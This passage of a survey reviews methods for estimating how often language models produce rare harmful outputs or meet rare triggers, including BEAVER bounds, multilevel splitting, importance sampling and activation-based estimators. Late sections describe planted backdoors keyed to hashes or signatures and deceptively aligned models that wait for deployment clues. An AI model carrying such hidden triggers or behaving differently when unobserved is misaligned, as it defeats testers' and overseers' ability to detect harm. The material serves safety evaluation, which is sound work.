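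Applying this method to harmful outputs requires a score that rises gradually. Readability scores do, so the chain can move step by step from a slightly difficult story to a very difficult one. A judge that answers only yes or no gives every harmless answer the same score, so the chain finds a harmful one only by chance, which takes about as long as plain sampling. Dorman and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no judgment with a smooth score that tracks the harm. They also point out that researchers could run the method through a commercial interface if it let them fix the opening of an answer and request a new ending.

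*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) likewise samples only from the original model. The method generates many answers in parallel and periodically shifts the sampling budget toward the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event. When methods of this kind copy a promising unfinished answer, they divide its probability among the copies, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than with plain sampling, on both small and large models. But the gain still depends on being able to tell, partway through an answer, that it is likely to end in the rare event.

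### Certain bounds from the tree of possible answers

All of these methods give estimates that could be wrong by chance. A language model also outputs its exact next-token probabilities, which researchers can use to prove bounds that don't depend on chance.

The possible answers to one prompt form a tree. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. If the target behavior is naming a forbidden ingredient, and a partial answer already names one, then every answer that starts this way is harmful, whatever the model writes next. Together, these answers have the same probability as the partial answer. If a search finds several such partial answers, none of which extends another, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the elicitation probability, because it includes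 only harmful answers and counts none of them twice.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute lower bounds this way. Their search favors partial answers that are both fairly probable and similar, in the model's activations, to known harmful text. If this guidance is poor, the search finds less harmful output, but the bound still holds.

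In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B received a request about explosives, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Tokens were sampled at temperature 1 from the ten most likely. The search proved that the probability of a forbidden keyword was at least 4.25×10⁻⁷. Plain sampling with the same budget found no such keyword, and its 95 percent interval for the probability ran from 0 to 0.052. An interval that wide implies only about 70 sampled answers, so the comparison shows little about how plain sampling would perform with a larger budget.

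The bounds can also be extremely loose. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about bank robbery under the same settings, 8.6 percent of plain samples contained a listed keyword, but the proved lower bound was 4.18×10⁻⁹, about 20 million times lower. Such a bound proves that a failure is possible and comes with examples, but a small value isn't evidence that the failure is rare.

An upper bound requires finding harmless answers as well. At any stage of the search, the tree's total probability of 1 divides into confirmed harmful answers, confirmed harmless answers and unresolved branches. In the worst case everything unresolved is harmful, so

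confirmed harmful ≤ p ≤ 1 − confirmed harmless.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both lower and upper bounds on the probability of harmful output. Its program always takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the branch is a finished answer, the judge classifies it. Otherwise, the program runs one forward pass of the model and adds a branch for each possible next token. It stops when every unresolved branch has a probability below a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expanding the tree reaches the tolerance in fewer forward passes.

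In the toy example, a model is asked to list files and answers with a computer command. Commands that delete files count as violations, and the tolerance is 0.08.

| Answer classified | Forward passes so far | Confirmed harmless | Confirmed harmful | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all files, with details | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 to 0.70 |
| List files | 3 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 to 0.52 |
| Print the home folder's name | 7 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 to 0.42 |
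| Delete the home folders | 8 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.42 |

The remaining 0.33 lies in branches that each have a probability below 0.08, so the program stops.

A real vocabulary has too many tokens to track every branch. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) restricts the model to its most likely tokens, so the guarantees hold for that restricted model. Wadhwa and colleagues also drop unlikely tokens but count their probability as unresolved, so their bounds hold for the full model at temperature 1.

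They tested whether five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, would leak email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text. Each test used 300 prompts with instructions that encouraged the bad behavior. The bounds were tightest for email addresses, which are short. After about 15 forward passes per prompt, Llama-3.3-70B's average probability of a leak lay between 47.7 and 49.0 percent. For toxic text, the average probability was between 76 and 98 percent for the same model and between 9 and 32 percent for Qwen3-4B. In the toxic text and insecure code tests, checking one prompt took about two minutes.

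Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if it produces a violation more than 10 percent of the time. On toxic text, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier, using 4.4 times fewer forward passes. But that verifier, like BEAVER, has to prove its result with certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct answers it has drawn. Ordinary statistical estimates from samples would do much better. If 10 of 20 sampled answers are toxic, the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is already above 27 percent. Twenty answers of 32 tokens take 640 forward passes, about as many as BEAVER used. For failures this common, BEAVER's advantage over sampling is therefore certainty more than saved compute.

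Wadhwa and colleagues also ran their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method on 50 prompts per task. For toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, it certified 20 prompts as risky, compared with BEAVER's 47. It could not certify any prompt as safe, because it computes no upper bound.

Proving that a failure is rare is much harder than proving that it is common. With a test like the keyword rule, the search can classify every answer that shares a harmful beginning without checking the rest, but it must check harmless answers to the end because the harm could still come later. To prove that a prompt fails less than once in 10,000 tries, the search must confirm harmless answers with a combined probability above 99.99 percent. Suppose a model writes an 80-token refusal and gives the most likely token a 90 percent probability at every step. Its most likely answer then has a probability of only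 about 2×10⁻⁴. Even if every other answer were as likely as this one, the search would have to check more than 4,500 answers, and most are far less likely.

In BEAVER's results, the gap closes slowly. For insecure code from Qwen3-4B, with answers capped at 32 tokens, lowering the tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ raised the average number of forward passes from about 220 to about 6,100 but reduced the unresolved probability only from 39 to 15 percent.

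Refusals cause the same problem. Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on the final answers of two reasoning models, after the reasoning was complete. In 301 cases, the reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse a request for toxic text. BEAVER could certify only one of those answers as safe, even though the threshold allowed a violation rate of up to 10 percent. The refusal could be phrased in so many ways that most of the probability lay in branches too improbable for the search to reach.

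## Estimating rare triggers by sampling where they are likelier

A researcher estimates a trigger probability by drawing many different inputs rather than sampling many answers to one prompt. In the simplest case, greedy decoding, each input either always triggers the target behavior or never does, so the only randomness is in which inputs are drawn.

Naive sampling draws inputs from the input distribution, runs the model on each and counts the triggers. As with sampled answers, estimating the trigger probability p with a typical relative error of 10 percent takes about 100 triggers, which means about 100/p draws. For p = 10⁻⁸, that is 10¹⁰ draws, or about 116 days at 1,000 inputs a second. A probability ten times smaller would take more than three years.

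Almost all of that effort goes to inputs that are far from triggering the behavior. Faster methods concentrate on the inputs that come closest to triggering it, while keeping track of how rare those inputs are.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Adaptive multilevel splitting estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Kahn and Harris used splitting in 1951 to study particle transmission. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to image classifiers and other networks with numerical inputs.

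The method needs a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure. For an image classifier, Webb and colleagues take the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so the classifier errs once s(x) reaches zero. Their input distribution makes every image within a small distance of a given image equally likely. For any rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, the probability of failure is then

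Pr[s(x) ≥ 0] = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K,

where P₁ is the chance that an input reaches L₁, and each later Pₖ is the chance that an input that has reached Lₖ₋₁ also reaches Lₖ.

The program chooses the levels as it goes. With 1,000 inputs, called particles, and a rule of keeping the top tenth, a run has these steps:

1. Draw 1,000 particles from the input distribution and score them.
2. Set the next level at the lowest score among the top 100 particles, or at zero if that score is already above zero. Record the fraction of particles that reach the level.
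3. Discard the particles below the level and copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Give each copy 20 small random moves, rejecting any move that takes it below the level. For input distributions that aren't uniform, the Metropolis–Hastings rule also rejects some moves toward less probable inputs.
5. Return to step 2. Once the level is zero, multiply the recorded fractions.

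Without the moves, no particle could ever score higher than the best of the first 1,000.

Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ takes eight levels, because 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸. With 1,000 particles and 20 moves per level, the run needs about 160,000 model calls. If the probability were 3×10⁻⁸, the first seven levels would bring the product to 10⁻⁷, and at the eighth about 30 percent of the particles would already have reached zero.

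The 160,000 calls give a less accurate estimate than the 10¹⁰ naive draws. Even if the particles at each level were independent, each level would add about 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. Eight levels would add 0.072, for a typical error of 27 percent. Reducing that to 10 percent would take about 7,200 particles per level and 1.2 million calls, still more than 8,000 times fewer than naive sampling needs. The advantage grows as the failure gets rarer. At 10⁻¹⁶, naive sampling needs 100 million times as many draws as at 10⁻⁸, while splitting needs twice as many levels and twice as many particles per level, or four times as many calls.

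But twenty moves may be too few, because copies start out identical, and the estimate can be biased if they stay clustered around the few inputs they were copied from. In their first experiment, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 particles and up to 1,000 moves per level. That is up to ten million calls per level, which is practical only for a very small network. They needed more moves for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) than on MNIST (handwritten digits), whose images have about a quarter as many input values.

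The first experiment used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough for exact verification, which shows that exactly 172 of the 500 tested properties can fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Naive sampling with 10¹⁰ inputs missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for a typical splitting run. Where failures were common enough for naive sampling to measure them well, the two methods agreed closely.

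The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters. Its estimates matched those from five million naive draws, and each run took 5 to 15 minutes instead of about an hour. But five million draws can reliably measure only failures more common than about one in 100,000, so this comparison doesn't test the method's much smaller estimates.

If a network cannot fail, the score never reaches zero and the program would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report zero. A result of zero does not prove that the network cannot fail, because failures may remain in a region too small for the search to reach. Webb and colleagues warn that this matters when an adversary chooses the inputs.

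Splitting is harder to apply to text than to images. A program can change every pixel by a tiny amount, but replacing one token with another can change the score abruptly. The score may also fail to guide the search. For example, if a model misbehaves only on an exact ten-token password, an input with nine correct tokens may score no higher than any other.

### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested whether such methods work on language models, using models small enough for naive sampling to supply the reference answers. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. The target behavior is the model assigning its highest next-token probability to one particular token. That token is harmless and only stands in for a rare behavior.

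The eight input distributions include hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, text in capital letters, and English and Spanish words. Each distribution draws every token independently, so even the English inputs are strings of unrelated words. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and used the other four only for the final test, with similar results.

For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counted how often the model ranked each token first. They picked 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per target. With that many calls, naive sampling would usually return an estimate of zero. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁶, for example, would have only a 6 percent chance of appearing.

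### Two ways to shift the inputs

Wu and Hilton's two best methods use importance sampling, as in the previous section, but draw the inputs rather than the answers from a substitute distribution. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random tokens and that the trigger is token A in first place followed by token B in second. The trigger's probability is 1/48,262², or 4.3×10⁻¹⁰, so naive sampling would find it on average once in 2.3 billion draws. A substitute distribution that puts A in first place half the time and, independently, B in second place half the time finds it in a quarter of draws. Each trigger found then has a weight of 1.7×10⁻⁹, and 100 draws estimate the probability with a typical error of 17 percent.

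The first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, learns such preferences for each position separately. If pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, the proposal uses

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T).

The score sᵢ(x) estimates how much token x at position i raises the target token's logit on average, and T controls how strongly the proposal favors high scores. At T = 1, a token whose score is 2.3 higher than another's becomes ten times as likely relative to it.

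The scores come from gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the logit. The program first draws 256 inputs from the original distribution, computes their gradients, updates the scores and draws again from the new proposal. After 256 rounds, it averages the importance-sampling estimates from each round.

This method can't represent interactions between tokens. Suppose the trigger is that the last two tokens are the same. No single token is then more useful than any other, so the program can't use the average gradients to choose which tokens to favor. A proposal that strongly favored one token would mostly find matching pairs of that token and would rarely find any of the other 48,261 matching pairs.

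The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, scores the whole input at once. Its proposal is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T),

where Mₜ(x) is the target token's logit on input x. Nobody can draw directly from this distribution, so the program takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Wu and Hilton adapted the way it suggests replacements from an automated jailbreak attack. They run 32 walks in parallel, discard the first 1,024 steps of each and compute the estimate from the next 2,048.

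The walk can favor matching pairs without favoring any particular token. But it changes one token at a time, so it has to pass through a mismatch to get from one pair to another. If the logit drops sharply at a mismatch, the walk may stay near the first pair it finds.

### Measuring the error of a tiny estimate

Ordinary squared error is almost useless at this scale. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, estimates of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰ both have a squared error close to zero. Wu and Hilton instead use the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

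p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when q = p and depends only on the ratio of the two, so a tenfold error counts the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. It penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates:

| Size of error | Loss if the estimate is too low | Loss if the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Factor of 10 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Factor of 100 | 94.4 | 3.6 |

This loss is also a proper scoring rule, so deliberately guessing high doesn't lower the expected loss. Someone who is unsure of the true probability minimizes the expected loss by reporting its average over the possibilities.

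An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, however, and the importance samplers return zero whenever they find no trigger. Wu and Hilton therefore transform every estimate x into axᶜ + b before scoring it. They fit a, b and c separately for each method, model and distribution, using the known answers for the other target tokens.

### Results on the small models

After this adjustment, both methods beat the baseline, which gives the same best-fitting estimate for every target. The baseline stands in for naive sampling, which would estimate zero for nearly every target. The table shows the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight input distributions.

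| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant estimate | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an overestimate by a factor of about 11 or an underestimate by a factor of about 4. Wu and Hilton also report the squared error of the logarithms, with a separate fit. By that measure, estimates on the four-layer model are typically off by a factor of about 5 for the walk, 7 for independent tokens and 14 for the constant estimate. The constant does this well because it is fitted to the known answers, which all lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, a range nobody would know in advance in real use.

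The independent-token method gets worse as the models grow, while the walk does not. Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which believes the reason is that larger models behave less like linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, and three small models are weak evidence of a trend.

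Results vary a great deal between distributions. One distribution contains lists such as "A for American R for Return", ending in a random letter for which the model has to supply a word. On the four-layer model, the walk's loss is 0.55, compared with 2.30 for independent tokens. The right word may depend on an interaction between tokens, because the last letter has to be matched to an earlier one. On Spanish tokens, the walk does worse, with a loss of 2.19 compared with 1.66 for independent tokens. On hexadecimal strings, the losses are 2.08 for the walk and 2.31 for independent tokens, not far below the constant's 2.48.

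The budgets were also not quite equal, because Wu and Hilton didn't count the walk's discarded steps, which bring its total to 98,304 model calls. Both methods also compute gradients, which naive sampling doesn't need. This extra computation is small next to the billions of calls that naive sampling would take, but the uncounted steps slightly favor the walk over the independent-token method.

### How reliable the benchmark is

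The reference answers are imprecise for the rarest targets. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ ranks first in only about four of 2³² draws. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, calculate that the reference's relative error is about 48 percent at this probability, 15 percent at 10⁻⁸ and 5 percent at 10⁻⁷. Choosing targets by their counts also admits some tokens whose true probability is below 10⁻⁹ but which happened to rank first more often than expected. Still, an error of 48 percent typically adds only about 0.1 to the loss, so noise in the references can't explain average losses of 1.5 or more.

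The adjustment before scoring is a more serious problem. It uses the true probabilities of other rare targets, which a developer testing a real model wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with unadjusted estimates and a loss that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty. Both importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets. On the four-layer model, with roughly equal penalties for estimates that are too high and too low, the average loss was 380 for the walk and 707 for independent tokens. The better of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods, which doesn't need to find a trigger, had an average loss of 47.

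This reverses Wu and Hilton's ranking, in which both importance samplers beat that method. The size of the gap depends heavily on the penalty for estimating zero, and Parulekar and Liu had also corrected an error in the extrapolation method's code. Repeated zeros are still a failure, because a developer can't tell which of two targets is the greater risk if a method returns zero for both, when one has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the other 10⁻⁹.

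Model size still matters after the change of loss. With unadjusted estimates, sampling tokens independently still does better on the one-layer model (225 against 456), and the walk still does better on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton's adjustment therefore does not explain the walk's advantage on the largest of these models.

The behaviors are also much simpler than those that worry developers. Wu and Hilton point out that a filter could easily block a single forbidden token, whereas a dangerous plan may take thousands of tokens and many interactions with the outside world. A token produced under greedy decoding has a score, its logit, that rises smoothly and has a gradient, but a judge's verdict on a long answer has neither property. The independent-token method requires inputs whose tokens are independent, which rules out ordinary sentences. The walk could use the model-written inputs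 that Wu and Hilton suggest, but they did not test this.

### Larger models

Parulekar and Liu's tests in 2026 still used the same three models. Larger models are harder to test partly because the reference answers require running the model on 4.3 billion inputs, which takes far more compute with billions of parameters than with four layers. Without reference answers, it is hard to tell whether an estimate of 10⁻⁹ is right.

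Work on larger models has mostly kept the prompt fixed and varied the answer. The importance sampling of Angell and colleagues, described in the previous section, is one example. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* studies rarer events, using more than 300 with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. It uses GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. In a typical event, a chosen token appears somewhere in the answer.

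The method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often and uses it as the proposal. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the program adjusts the penalty's strength according to how uneven the importance weights are. If the penalty is too weak, the copy learns only a few ways of producing the event and the estimate is far too low. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, including training. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. In the same study, the Markov chains of Dorman and colleagues found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

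These results have much better reference values than Wu and Hilton's benchmark. At every step of an ordinary answer, the model gives the target token some probability, even if it then writes something else. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over many answers, estimates the probability of the event. For the rarest events, the error in these reference values was about 1 percent. This method doesn't help when the input varies and decoding is greedy, because each input then triggers the event with a probability of either one or zero.

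The method of Liu and colleagues from the previous section also applies splitting to larger models, using their answers. The program sorts unfinished answers into groups by how promising they look and gives each group about the same number of continuations, even if one group is far less probable than another. The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups, because the model itself writes every continuation. Splitting on images isn't guaranteed to be unbiased, because it depends on random moves that may not spread the copies far enough.

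In principle, the same procedure could apply to inputs. If a language model writes the prompts, a program could pause it partway through, copy the most promising unfinished prompts and let the model complete them. This would allow natural sentences as inputs without random token replacements. But the program would need a way to tell from an unfinished prompt whether the finished one is likely to trigger the behavior.

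Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can serve as an importance sampler if the researcher can compute the weights. Importance sampling, in turn, depends on finding triggers, even with a larger model or a better proposal, because a search that finds none gives an estimate of zero. ARC notes that splitting could be adapted to its benchmark but would have the same limitation. For the earlier SHA-256 example, these methods would return zero, even though the trigger probability is easy to calculate.

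## Estimating rare triggers without finding one

In the earlier SHA-256 example, a program misbehaves only if the SHA-256 hash of its input equals one fixed string. Searching for such an input is hopeless, but Wu and Hilton point out that the probability of misbehavior is easy to estimate by modeling the hash as random. Each of its 256 bits has a one-half chance of matching the fixed string, and treating the bits as independent gives (1/2)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

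This calculation relies on how the program works and doesn't require finding a trigger. It also doesn't prove that a trigger exists. There are about 9×10⁷⁴ inputs of 16 tokens, so the chance that any of them is a trigger is below 1 percent, but the best estimate of the trigger probability is still 10⁻⁷⁷. The calculation treats two quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to be related, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls a presumption of independence.

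### Planted triggers and models that wait

Someone who trains or modifies a model could plant a trigger, known as a backdoor, with the same property. The attacker picks a long random phrase, computes its SHA-256 hash, and builds into the model a check against that hash, but not the phrase itself. An inspector who finds the check can read the hash but can't recover the phrase from it. The attacker knows the phrase and can set off the behavior at any time.

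A digital signature makes the backdoor more flexible because the attacker can turn any request into a trigger by signing it. The model misbehaves whenever a prompt carries a valid signature. Signing requires a secret key, so an observer who sees one signed request still can't sign a different one.

In both examples, an inspector could see that the model contains a check. But an attacker might hide the check so well that nobody can efficiently tell the altered model from a clean one. The Alignment Research Center's family of functions from the first section, half with a single trigger and half with none, has this property. Estimation without search can therefore help with triggers that are hard to find, but not with triggers whose existence is hard to detect. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, studies a formal notion of backdoors.

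A model could also end up with a hidden trigger that nobody planted. One case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until some clue shows that it is in deployment. Testers can easily imitate some clues, such as the date in Hilton's example of a model that waits for 2032, but others may be impossible to imitate. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but testers can't produce the correct factors.

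An accurate estimate would not help much here either. Each factor has 1,024 bits, so a random 1,024-bit number matches one of them with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Even an input distribution designed to include such numbers would give a trigger probability too small to distinguish from that of harmless accidents. The methods below are most useful between these extremes, where testers can describe a distribution that contains the trigger but can't find the trigger by sampling. In his 2025 talk, Hilton argued that white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, are more promising for this problem than methods that only observe its outputs.

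### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton tested their importance samplers alongside Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which applies a presumption of independence to a language model's activations. In their small models, the last activation before the logits is a list of 512 numbers, which a fixed matrix converts into one logit per token. This activation alone therefore determines whether the target token ranks first.

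The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the last activation for each.
2. Shift and rescale the activations so that every direction has mean zero and variance one, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. This is called whitening.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that puts the target token first, and take its direction. If activations followed a normal distribution, this vector would be the likeliest one to trigger the behavior.
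4. Split each activation into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b and compute the share of combinations that put the target token first.

If S is the set of activations for which the target token ranks first, the estimate is

(1/n²) · #{(i, j) : aᵢ + bⱼ ∈ S}.

Evaluating the combinations requires no further runs of the model. For each b, the values of a that work form a single interval, so the program sorts the a's once and looks up how many fall in that interval instead of checking all n² pairs.

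With n = 2¹⁶, or 65,536 samples, there are 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion. Suppose that the target token ranks first only when a and b are both unusually high, that each is high for one input in 10,000, and that the two are independent. The trigger probability is then 10⁻⁸. Among 65,536 samples, a and b are each high in six or seven, but the chance that any sample has both is below 0.1 percent. Recombination produces about 43 combinations with both among the 4.3 billion, which gives the correct probability of 10⁻⁸.

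At 10⁻⁹, about two samples would have a high a and about two would have a high b, which gives about four combinations. This is close to the method's limit, and roughly one run in four would produce no such combination.

Recombination saves samples only if both a and b influence the trigger. Wu and Hilton analyze the case where a and b follow normal distributions and an input is a trigger when a weighted sum of the two is high. With equal weights, estimating a probability p takes about p^(−1/2) samples, or 32,000 for p = 10⁻⁹. If b counts twice as much as a, it takes about p^(−5/9), or 100,000. If only a matters, the method needs a billion samples, the same as naive sampling. Since a has one dimension and b has 511, b would have nearly all the influence for most directions, so the choice of direction in step 3 is important.

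The method also needs a and b to be independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. In the example above, suppose a and b are always extreme on the same inputs, but each is as likely to be very low as very high, regardless of the other. Their correlation is zero, yet both are very high on one input in 20,000. QLD would still estimate about 10⁻⁸, which is 5,000 times too low. If the two were never extreme on the same input, the true probability would be zero, but QLD would again estimate about 10⁻⁸.

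On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, this error matters more than a shortage of samples. QLD's average Itakura–Saito loss was 1.70 on the one-layer model, 2.09 on the two-layer model and 2.16 on the four-layer model, which is better than the best constant estimate but worse than both importance samplers. With many more than 65,536 samples, QLD's results improved and then leveled off, still behind the importance samplers. On hexadecimal strings, QLD barely beat the constant estimate on the four-layer model, with a loss of 2.43 against 2.48.

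However, QLD takes much less compute when there are many targets. It reuses the same 65,536 samples for all 256 target tokens, while the importance samplers start again for each token and need about 17 million model calls in total. Wu and Hilton's simpler extrapolation method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, hardly improved on the constant estimate.

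### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu replace the recombination with adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. They call their method Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Unlike text, activations are continuous, so a program can move them in small steps.

The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target ranks first once the score passes zero. The program starts with 2,000 whitened activations from real inputs. At each level it keeps about the top 40 percent by score, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and tries 900 small moves on each. Each move adds random noise and a push toward more typical activations, and the program rejects any move that takes the score below the current level's threshold. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels and 41 million moves. Each move requires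 only the last step of the model's computation, but the method still takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD.

When splitting works on inputs, the input distribution determines how rare each input is. Nobody knows the exact distribution of activations, so Parulekar and Liu use a fitted one. After whitening, they treat each of the 512 coordinates as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. The probability that a coordinate exceeds 6 is about 10⁻⁹ under a standard normal distribution and about 9×10⁻⁴ under the Student-t, nearly a million times higher. GA-AMLS therefore still assumes independence, but the assumption is part of a distribution that researchers can inspect and replace.

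### How the penalty changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu compared the methods with their Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which stays finite when an estimate is zero. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p^(α−2) ∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The integral adds up a penalty for every value t between the truth and the estimate. The parameter α controls how much larger the penalty is for values near zero. At α = 1.5, an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor receive about the same penalty, and above 1.5 the underestimate receives a larger one. The small constant ε keeps the penalty for a zero estimate finite. The factor in front of the integral makes the penalty for a tenfold error nearly the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

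For a true probability of 10⁻⁸ and the values of ε in Parulekar and Liu's main comparison, the losses are:

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 51 | 960 |
| Zero | 103 | about 30,000 |

Like the Itakura–Saito loss, this one is a proper scoring rule.

The ranking of the two activation methods depends on α. The next table gives their average losses over the eight input distributions, using unadjusted estimates.

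| Penalty | Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal (α = 1.5) | GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Roughly equal (α = 1.5) | QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | QLD | 8 | 2,020 | 860 |

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS has less overall bias, but its errors vary more between targets, and some of its estimates are far too low. At α = 2, a few such estimates account for most of its average loss. Even QLD's average loss of 2,020 on the two-layer model comes mostly from hexadecimal strings. Both methods still do far better than the importance samplers, whose estimates of zero give them average losses between 84,000 and 538,000 at α = 2.

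Parulekar and Liu conclude that an auditor checking for catastrophic failures may prefer QLD's overestimates, while a developer who wants to avoid false alarms may prefer GA-AMLS. But QLD's advantage at α = 2 comes partly from the safety margin that overestimating provides. Multiplying every GA-AMLS estimate by a fixed factor might provide some of the same protection, but choosing the factor would again require cases where the true value is known.

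GA-AMLS's lead at α = 1.5 is also less secure than it appears in the table, because the reference values for the rarest targets are noisy. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets that ranked first in fewer than 20 or 50 of the 4.3 billion reference draws, GA-AMLS no longer led on every model. It did lead on all three models for targets with 50 to 200 occurrences (probabilities of roughly 1×10⁻⁸ to 5×10⁻⁸). The advantage therefore seems real for rare targets, but not for the more common ones.

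Repeating a run doesn't expose these errors. Parulekar and Liu ran both methods five times on 264 targets, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2 percent of the variance in the error, so a method that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 on some target will usually be wrong by about the same factor when rerun on that target.

### Errors in the tail and activations without inputs

Both methods use ordinary activations to estimate how likely very rare ones are. A sample of 65,536 activations provides little information about the shape of the distribution at one in a billion, so the estimate there depends largely on the assumed shape. Parulekar and Liu tested this with the two-layer model on 12 targets per input distribution, measuring the share of estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. On hexadecimal strings, that share was about 0 percent with three degrees of freedom,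 8 percent with their default of five, 50 percent with ten and 92 percent with a normal distribution. On the other two input distributions, the choice of shape made little difference.

Parulekar and Liu also tried a Student-t distribution in which all coordinates share one tail, so that extreme values tend to occur together. This reduced the 8 percent to zero. The 8 percent was only one of 12 targets, so the result is weak evidence for any particular replacement. But the steep rise toward the normal distribution shows how badly a fitted distribution can fail in the tail. They chose the heavy-tailed distribution using targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which naive sampling can measure. A developer could do the same, but would have to assume that the choice still holds for events 10,000 times rarer.

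An activation that ranks the target token first may also correspond to no real input. Activation space is continuous, but there are only finitely many inputs of a given length, so the sampler can reach a point that no input produces and count it as a trigger. The estimate would then be positive even if no input triggered the behavior. Fitting the distribution to real activations makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. QLD's synthetic combinations have the same problem.

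The opposite error, underestimation, is more worrying for planted triggers. Suppose a network computes the SHA-256 hash of its input and sets one number in its last activation to 1 if the hash matches a stored value, and to 0 otherwise. That number will be 0 in all 65,536 samples, and so in all 4.3 billion of QLD's combinations. If only this number can set off the behavior, QLD will estimate zero, as the importance samplers do. The figure of 10⁻⁷⁷ comes from tracing the bits through the computation, while QLD and GA-AMLS use only the last activations.

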